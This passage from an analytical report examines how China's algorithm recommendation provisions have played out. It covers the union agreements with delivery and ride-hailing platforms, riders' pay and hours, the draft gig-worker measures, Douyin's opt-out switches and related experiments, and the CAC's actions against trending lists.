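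The federation held 68 meetings to collect workers' views, according to 法治日报's *18家重点平台企业全部完成协商签订协议* (2026). On 26 November it announced that eighteen platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight and parcel delivery had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. People's Daily Online's *协商成果“含金量”体现在哪？* (2026) gives the federation's summary of the terms:

| Subject | Main terms |
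|---|---|
| Transparency | Platforms publish their rules on dispatch, pricing and worker scores. The courier company SF gives 30 days' notice of major changes that affect income |
| Pay | Meituan and Taobao end fines for lateness. The freight platform Huolala cuts its overall commission to about 9 percent. Didi and T3, both ride-hailing companies, write the local minimum hourly wage into their agreements |
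| Appeals | People take over more of the decisions on who is at fault. T3 answers drivers' appeals within 72 hours |
| Welfare | Huolala runs a fund for drivers in need, and Meituan continues its pension subsidies |

Some of these terms cover changes that the platforms had already promised or made. Meituan had promised to end its fines seven months before the guidelines came out, and Huolala had cut its commission under pressure from SAMR. Including such a change in an agreement may make it harder for a platform to withdraw.

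The minimum wage clause could matter more. Its value depends on whether the time drivers spend waiting for passengers counts as working time, which the summary does not specify.

### How many workers there are

Official totals for these workers range from tens of millions to hundreds of millions because they count different groups. 第一财经's *外卖骑手的稳定与自由，如何兼顾？* (2026) distinguishes the two that people most often confuse: everyone in flexible employment, and the smaller group in "new forms of employment", who are mostly platform workers. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) gives a research centre's projection, and Xinhua gives the figures for riders and injury insurance.

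| Number of people | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 320 million | Flexible employment, projection for 2026 | Sixth Tone |
| Over 200 million | Flexible employment, government report of December 2025 | 第一财经 |
| About 84 million | New forms of employment, survey of 2022 | 第一财经 |
| 34.59 million | Members of the injury insurance scheme, July 2026 | Xinhua |
| Over 25 million | Workers under the eighteen agreements | People's Daily Online |
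| Over 10 million | Delivery riders | Xinhua |

Global Times' *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers* (2026) uses the 200 million figure for workers in new forms of employment, which more than doubles the size of that group. The agreements cover roughly three in ten of the 84 million workers, though the share is uncertain because the survey is four years old and many people work for several platforms.

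Counts of delivery riders include many people who deliver only occasionally. About 7.45 million people earned money from deliveries on Meituan in 2023, according to 第一财经's *全国骑手过剩1600万了吗？* (2026). Nearly half worked fewer than 30 days that year, and only 11 percent worked 260 days or more.

### Huolala's freight rates

Competition law produced one of the clearest gains in pay. SAMR supervised antitrust corrections at Huolala, whose app matches van and truck drivers with customers. In July 2026, SAMR announced that the company had stopped using algorithms to push down freight rates and dropped its rules on exclusive vehicle stickers. According to *整治“内卷式”竞争！* (张, 2026), the average commission fell from about 11 percent to 9, and Huolala refunded 120 million yuan in unreasonable fees.

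On a 500-yuan trip, the lower commission leaves the driver about ten yuan more. SAMR put the total saving at over 1.3 billion yuan a year. These are the regulator's own figures, but they are much more precise than most claims about delivery riders. As in the Trip.com case, SAMR used antitrust powers and did not need the provisions.

### The draft measures of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 the labour ministry published draft measures on workers in new forms of employment, drawn up with six other departments. Tang (2026), in *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*, reports that the draft has 54 articles. The comment period ended on 8 November. The measures would bind platforms only once the ministry adopts them.

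The draft is much more specific than Article 20. According to Sixth Tone, a platform would have 48 hours to answer a worker's challenge over pay, hours, assessment or an account ban. A person would have to review serious decisions, such as suspending a worker from taking orders. This would cover suspensions under Meituan's points card. Platforms would also have to explain their algorithms to workers and avoid targets that encourage overwork.

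Under the draft, workers who meet the legal test for employment would get a labour contract, and those in looser arrangements would get a written agreement on pay and protection. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers the protection of this second group the draft's biggest breakthrough. The draft could strengthen Article 20, which relies on other law for its penalties, because it would be the first departmental rule written for these workers. But most of the draft's own penalties, such as orders to pay missing wages, also come from existing law.

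### Accidents, hours and income

The accident figures that critics cite predate the provisions. Shanghai had 117 road accidents involving couriers and food riders in 2017, which killed nine people and injured 134, according to Sina Online. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* adds that 196 accidents in Chengdu killed or injured 155 people in the first seven months of 2018. These figures show that the work was dangerous then, but not whether it has become safer.

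Meituan's statement that riders' interests remained broadly stable during the card's trials does not settle this either, because it included no accident numbers. Meituan introduced the card in some cities before others, so a better test would compare accidents over the same months in cities with and without it. Claims on the injury insurance scheme, which covers workers hurt while carrying out an order, could supply the data.

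More figures are available on hours, but they come from Meituan. Since December 2024 its app has prompted riders to rest after they have carried orders for eight hours in a day and logged them off after twelve. The company told Workers' Daily that riders average five to six hours a day and that only 0.54 percent reach the limit on a given day. One rider said the app had logged him off more than 200 times in a little over a year and he was now less tired.

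Average working time includes people who deliver for only an hour or two, so it is a poor measure of how long full-time riders work. The recorded hours also exclude time spent waiting for orders. Some riders who reach the limit on one platform keep working on another, and the first platform cannot count those hours.

Some independent reporting suggests that riders' incomes are falling. 郑 interviewed more than ten riders in Beijing in July 2026, and nearly all the crowdsourced ones said their income had fallen by a third to a half in a year. One used to deliver 70 or 80 orders a day and now delivered about 40. Another said the average payment per order had dropped from eight or nine yuan to three or four. A rider who had been out for seven hours had earned 124 yuan, or less than 18 yuan an hour.

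The sample is small, and riders did unusually well in the summer of 2025 because platforms were spending heavily on subsidies to win customers. The extra orders drew in many new riders who stayed when the subsidies ended. But riders lose far more from a fall of four or five yuan on every order than they gain from no longer paying an occasional fine. One of the riders had grazed his leg in a crash during the lunchtime rush, months after Meituan and Taobao had promised to stop fining people for lateness.

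### What caused the changes

It is hard to attribute any particular change to Article 20. Meituan's first trial began in the year the provisions took effect, but regulators had already told platforms to relax their deadlines and assessments in the July 2021 guidance. Both texts also followed the outcry over the 2020 magazine investigation, to which Sheehan traces the clause on worker scheduling.

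The later changes follow later regulatory pressure more closely. The Quanzhou trial and the twelve-hour limit both date from December 2024, a month after the 2024–25 campaign began. Under the negative list, platforms agreed in 2026 to let riders adjust how many orders they carry at once, and Didi lowered its maximum commission from 29 to 27 percent. SAMR's antitrust work came before the union agreement with Huolala. The red-light system started in one city.

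Competition may also have helped. Meituan announced the end of its fines in August 2025, when the subsidy war had made riders scarce and given the company a good reason to treat them better. This link is only a guess based on the timing. If it is right, platforms have less reason to be generous now that riders outnumber orders.

### Enforcement, contractors and independent unions

Critics doubt that better rules will change much without stronger enforcement. The Next Web argues that companies widely acknowledged the 2021 labour guidance but applied it narrowly, and that delivery times kept shrinking, though it gives no figures for delivery times after 2021. CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) reports that analysts have similar doubts about the October draft.

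The main reply is that pressure on platforms now comes from above the ministries. In April 2026 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines that give workers a right to know about algorithm rules and take part in making them. The Next Web considers these guidelines harder to ignore than guidance from a ministry. The economist Pan Helin told 赵 that the union talks, with local follow-up and supervision, create a mechanism for making platforms keep their promises. He may be right, but the federation's summary of the agreements mentions no penalty for a platform that breaks one.

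Another weakness is that the agreements do not yet protect people at small platforms, franchise outlets and outsourcing firms, as 王 (2026) points out in *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严*. The federation plans a second round of talks with local branches and major contractors. The October draft would make platforms chiefly responsible for overseeing their contractors' employment practices, and a worker could name both the platform and the contractor in a legal dispute. That would help dedicated riders most, because they work for contractors but the platform sets their deadlines.

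A more basic objection is that riders are not free to organise independently. Chinese law does not allow unions outside the official federation, and police have detained riders who tried to organise strikes. Riders who dislike the agreement their union signs therefore cannot choose a different union, and they have few ways to pressure a platform that refuses their demands.

Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University, defends the official model. He told 陆 and 陈 that platform workers are too numerous, varied and mobile to organise within a single company, and that industry unions have the reach and strength to bargain for them. He also thinks talks that prevent disputes are better than confrontation. His argument addresses the problem of scattered workers well, but it does not explain what riders can do when the union's priorities differ from theirs. On 2 December 2026 the federation set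 up a 49-member expert committee on algorithm negotiation. According to 法治日报's *全国总工会成立平台劳动规则和算法协商专家委员会* (2026), the committee includes workers who are to report riders' and drivers' demands and monitor the agreements, but the federation appointed them.

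## Opt-outs compared with control of public opinion

Article 17 lets users refuse personalised recommendations, while Articles 6 and 11 set out what platforms must promote to everyone. Both apply to the same feeds, so a user who opts out still sees a front page that has to favour mainstream values. The CAC oversees both sets of rules, and they cover largely the same companies, so the records of the two sets of rules are easier to compare than those for hotel prices and food deliveries.

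### What users can refuse

Article 17 lets a platform offer users either a non-personalised option or an off switch. The non-personalised option could mean showing everyone the videos that are popular that day. A literal off switch would disable much of a typical app, because the provisions also count ranking and search filtering as recommendation.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, seems to have chosen the milder option. Its "one-click" switch stops recommendations based on personal factors, but users can still watch videos that the app selects in other ways.

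The right to delete tags gives users only limited control over recommendations. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. Deleting the tag "football" does not erase the record of every match clip a user watched to the end. Toner doubted that Douyin could display such data concisely even if the company wanted to.

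The duty to explain algorithms with a "major influence" on users is vague because the provisions do not define the phrase. It could plausibly apply when a platform quietly reduces the visibility of a video maker's posts so that they suddenly reach almost nobody, a practice known as shadow banning. Friedmann (2026) concludes in *Great Disappearance Acts* that the provisions only partly remedy shadow banning and fall short on fairness, transparency and redress.

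### Does the switch work?

The large platforms had built opt-out switches by the time the provisions took effect, but did not make them easy to find. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese commentary from that time, describes a test on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao. Its writer, an IT professional, needed some time to find the switches in several major apps, even when looking for them. The commentary suggests that regulators consider making platforms ask permission before personalising anything.

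The map app Amap explains how to turn off personalised recommendations in *高德算法原理说明*, an undated explanation of its algorithms. Users open "My", then "Settings", "About Amap" and "Privacy settings", where they can switch the recommendations off. This takes about five taps, one of them on a menu where few people would look for such a setting, and Article 17 sets no maximum number of taps. Amap says users who cannot find the button can contact customer service.

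No published test seems to have checked whether the switches turn back on after an update or a new login. An auditor could test this quite cheaply by recording the setting on a set of phones every week for a few months.

More is known about the personal data that apps continue to use after a user opts out. Amap's switch covers personalised recommendations, but its search algorithm, which has a separate filing number, also uses location and past behaviour. In its instructions for the switch, Amap does not promise that using it will change search results.

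The best app audit, *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compared versions of 634 Chinese iPhone apps from early 2020 and late 2021. Many more of the later versions asked for consent, but users who refused often had to leave the app, so a consent screen did not always give them much choice. Fewer apps collected data without consent, though many still contained tracking software. The audit ended before Article 17 took effect in March 2022, so any improvement it found cannot be a result of the article being in force.

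### How many people opt out

There appears to be no public figure for how many people use the opt-out switch on any major platform. Toner found it hard to imagine many people turning off personalisation on Douyin, because the recommendations are central to enjoying the app. That is plausible, but Toner was predicting the effect of a draft of the rules.

A trial at Peking University should provide some evidence. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned to divide 1,200 Douyin users into three equal groups. Two groups would read that switching off personalisation can reduce overuse and that it can broaden their sources of information, with the order reversed for one group. The third would read an unrelated text. Participants would upload screenshots of the setting, and the researchers would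 ask those who had turned personalisation back on why they had done so.

The registration contains no results. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more, so it might miss a message that persuaded one user in twenty. It would also measure how people respond to a prompt that ordinary users do not get.

Platforms could answer the question from their own records. They can also study the effects of less personalisation. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2020), for example, describes an experiment that removed personal data from Alibaba's home-page recommendations for 555,800 customers. Article 28 of the provisions requires platforms to keep network records and give inspectors data, so the CAC could ask for the number of opt-outs and publish it.

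### What happens without personalisation

Opting out may have lasting effects. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers paid some Douyin users to go without personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin significantly less than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. The group that had stopped using the app returned to its previous habits and reported worse mental health. Neither group's opinions became more or less polarised.

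This is encouraging for Article 17, but the participants probably did not use the opt-out switch. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) appears to be the registration for the same trial. Users in the registered trial, which ran from May to July 2022, logged out of their accounts to stop the algorithm. Logging out also removes other account functions, so it is a bigger change than turning off one setting.

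*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a repeat of the experiment planned for 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Participants would earn an extra 10 yuan for each week they stayed logged out, and a program would check their online status eight times a day. The researchers also planned to examine whether Douyin's recommendations became less engaging after the first month. If so, people in the earlier experiment may have watched less afterwards simply because the algorithm had four weeks less data about them.

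### The campaign against repetitive feeds

The provisions put little pressure on platforms to vary their feeds. Article 12 only encourages them to reduce repetition and mix in other content, and neither penalty article covers it. The 2024–25 campaign went further, with regulators pressing platforms to let users manage their interest tags and disable personalised recommendations, according to Caixin's *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China’s Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025). Article 17 had required both since 2022.

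Douyin announced ten transparency measures in January 2025 and opened a website about its algorithm in March. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* reports that the site had more than two million visits in under a year, which is few for a country with 1.1 billion internet users. The site later added an animated demonstration of how the app selects a video.

The new controls are probably more useful than the explanations. On 22 May 2025 the CAC announced that Douyin now let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*). Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle and shopping platform, had introduced a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. But a CAC official admitted that some features worked poorly, that recommended content was often low quality and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. The CAC did not publish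 any measure of how varied the feeds were before or after the campaign.

Making feeds more varied can also expose users to more official messages. The video platform Kuaishou combined new user controls and an opt-out with a "positive algorithm" initiative, according to Sixth Tone. It promised traffic that it valued at 100 billion yuan, along with 1 billion yuan in cash incentives, for trustworthy, high-quality material. Users might see a wider range of videos as a result, but Kuaishou would decide which ones got the extra traffic.

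### Trending lists

Weibo's trending list shows how closely a platform can follow the public-opinion clauses. At a forum hosted by a CAC bureau in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that 96 percent of the current-affairs topics on the list in 2024 came from media outlets. *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (李政葳, 雷渺鑫 and 周仕兴, 2025) reports that Weibo lets these outlets label their posts, for example as "official response", and gives labelled original content extra weight. The number of top-ten topics hosted by media outlets rose 90 percent from the first half of 2024 to the second.

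These are Weibo's own figures, and there is no comparison with the years before the provisions. But they describe a change in what users see, and the platforms have published no such information about opt-outs.

The CAC was not satisfied, and in September 2025 it acted against five platforms in less than two weeks, according to Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025).

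| Date | Platform | What the CAC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Xiaohongshu | Celebrity news and trivial topics high on the trending list |
| 20 September | Weibo | Large amounts of celebrity gossip and trivia on trending lists |
| 20 September | Kuaishou | Celebrity gossip and trivia on the main trending list |
| 23 September | Toutiao, a news app | Unsuitable content on the trending list and landing page |
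| 23 September | UC Browser | Sensitive court or police cases, online abuse and breaches of children's privacy on trending lists |

The penalties were mild. Local offices of the CAC summoned the companies, issued warnings, set deadlines for corrections and ordered them to hold the responsible staff to account. Reuters' headline, *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025), mentions fines, but the report describes only warnings and disciplinary measures. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that Weibo nevertheless set up a task force and promised to upgrade its algorithms and highlight topics of public value.

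The CAC did not need the provisions for these cases. It acted against Xiaohongshu under its rules on the "ecology" of online content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform* (2025). Those rules took effect in March 2020, two years before the provisions. The CAC's statements on Weibo and Kuaishou cite the same rules "and other relevant regulations", as translated in Deep News' *Cyberspace Regulators Take Legal Action Against Weibo Platform for Disrupting Online Ecosystem* (2025) and GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025). That phrase may include the provisions, but the CAC named only the older rules.

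Article 32 leaves such breaches to other law, and for trending lists that law already existed and the CAC was used to enforcing it.

Individual users can face harsher treatment than platforms. During a campaign against "negative sentiments" in autumn 2025, four influencers with tens of millions of followers each lost their accounts within a week, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). Their posts disappeared from Weibo, Douyin and other platforms.

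There seems to be no comparable series of public penalties for hidden or defective opt-outs. Difficulty of proof cannot be the main reason, because an inspector with a phone could count the taps needed to reach an opt-out in a few minutes. Perhaps the CAC considers a switch adequate as long as it exists, or it may care more about the trending lists.

### Paid rankings

Some controls on trending lists, such as Article 14's ban on rigging them, serve both users and censors. If a talent agency buys a singer a place on a trending list, users get a false idea of what is popular, and honest competitors lose attention. The CAC also loses some of its control over what the public talks about.

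China's notice on "fan circles", the organised groups of fans who raise money and vote for celebrities, combines consumer protection with control of public opinion. *Notice Concerning Further Strengthening Control Over the “Fan Circle” Mess*, translated by DigiChina, includes instructions to pursue foreign websites that provide ranking votes and fundraising. Under the notice, local officials must treat the control of fan circles as a matter of "online political security and ideological security". Fans may well save money as a result, even if that was not the main reason for the rule.

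### What the provisions are for

Observers have disagreed about the purpose of the provisions since the draft came out. In March 2022, the South China Morning Post described them as Beijing's latest effort to curb Big Tech's influence on online opinion. In DigiChina's collection of expert views, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University called the draft the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how platforms present and prioritise content. But he also saw in it real concern for consumers and workers, and a paternalistic interest in online morality that went beyond politics.

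In the same collection, Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute gave more weight to consumer protection. He saw the draft as part of a backlash against large platforms and as partly intended to protect consumers and give them choices. Sheehan and Du explain the rules more broadly, arguing that journalists, academics and public anger helped shape them within limits set by the Communist Party.

The drafting history fits this last account best. The August 2021 draft already included provisions on "positive energy" and on protecting consumers and workers. The final text added articles on older users and monopolies, which would not have been necessary if the only aim had been to control information.

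The low fines are weak evidence either way. Creemers explained that a 1996 limit prevented ministries from imposing fines above 30,000 yuan for such breaches of their own rules. He expected the limit to rise after a change in the law on penalties, and the final text raised the maximum fine.

The filing trigger's focus on public opinion is the best evidence that control of information comes first. The registration of delivery algorithms only slightly complicates this. Pi and colleagues describe filing as a way to address social risks, including threats to stability. Angry riders are such a risk, so the government can have a political reason to protect them while still preventing them from organising independently.

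Enforcement follows the division of work between the agencies. The CAC publicly penalises platforms over content, while SAMR fined Trip.com under competition law. Information control appears to matter most if one looks only at the CAC, but the size of the fines alone suggests the opposite. Sheehan and Du's explanation can account for both, but it does not explain why the CAC has been much more active on trending lists than on opt-outs, which are also its responsibility.

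Creemers noted that the draft followed other recent Chinese laws in strengthening people's rights against companies without giving them strong rights against the state. A Douyin user can therefore tell the company to stop using her viewing history, but she has no similar right to refuse content that the government wants Douyin to promote.
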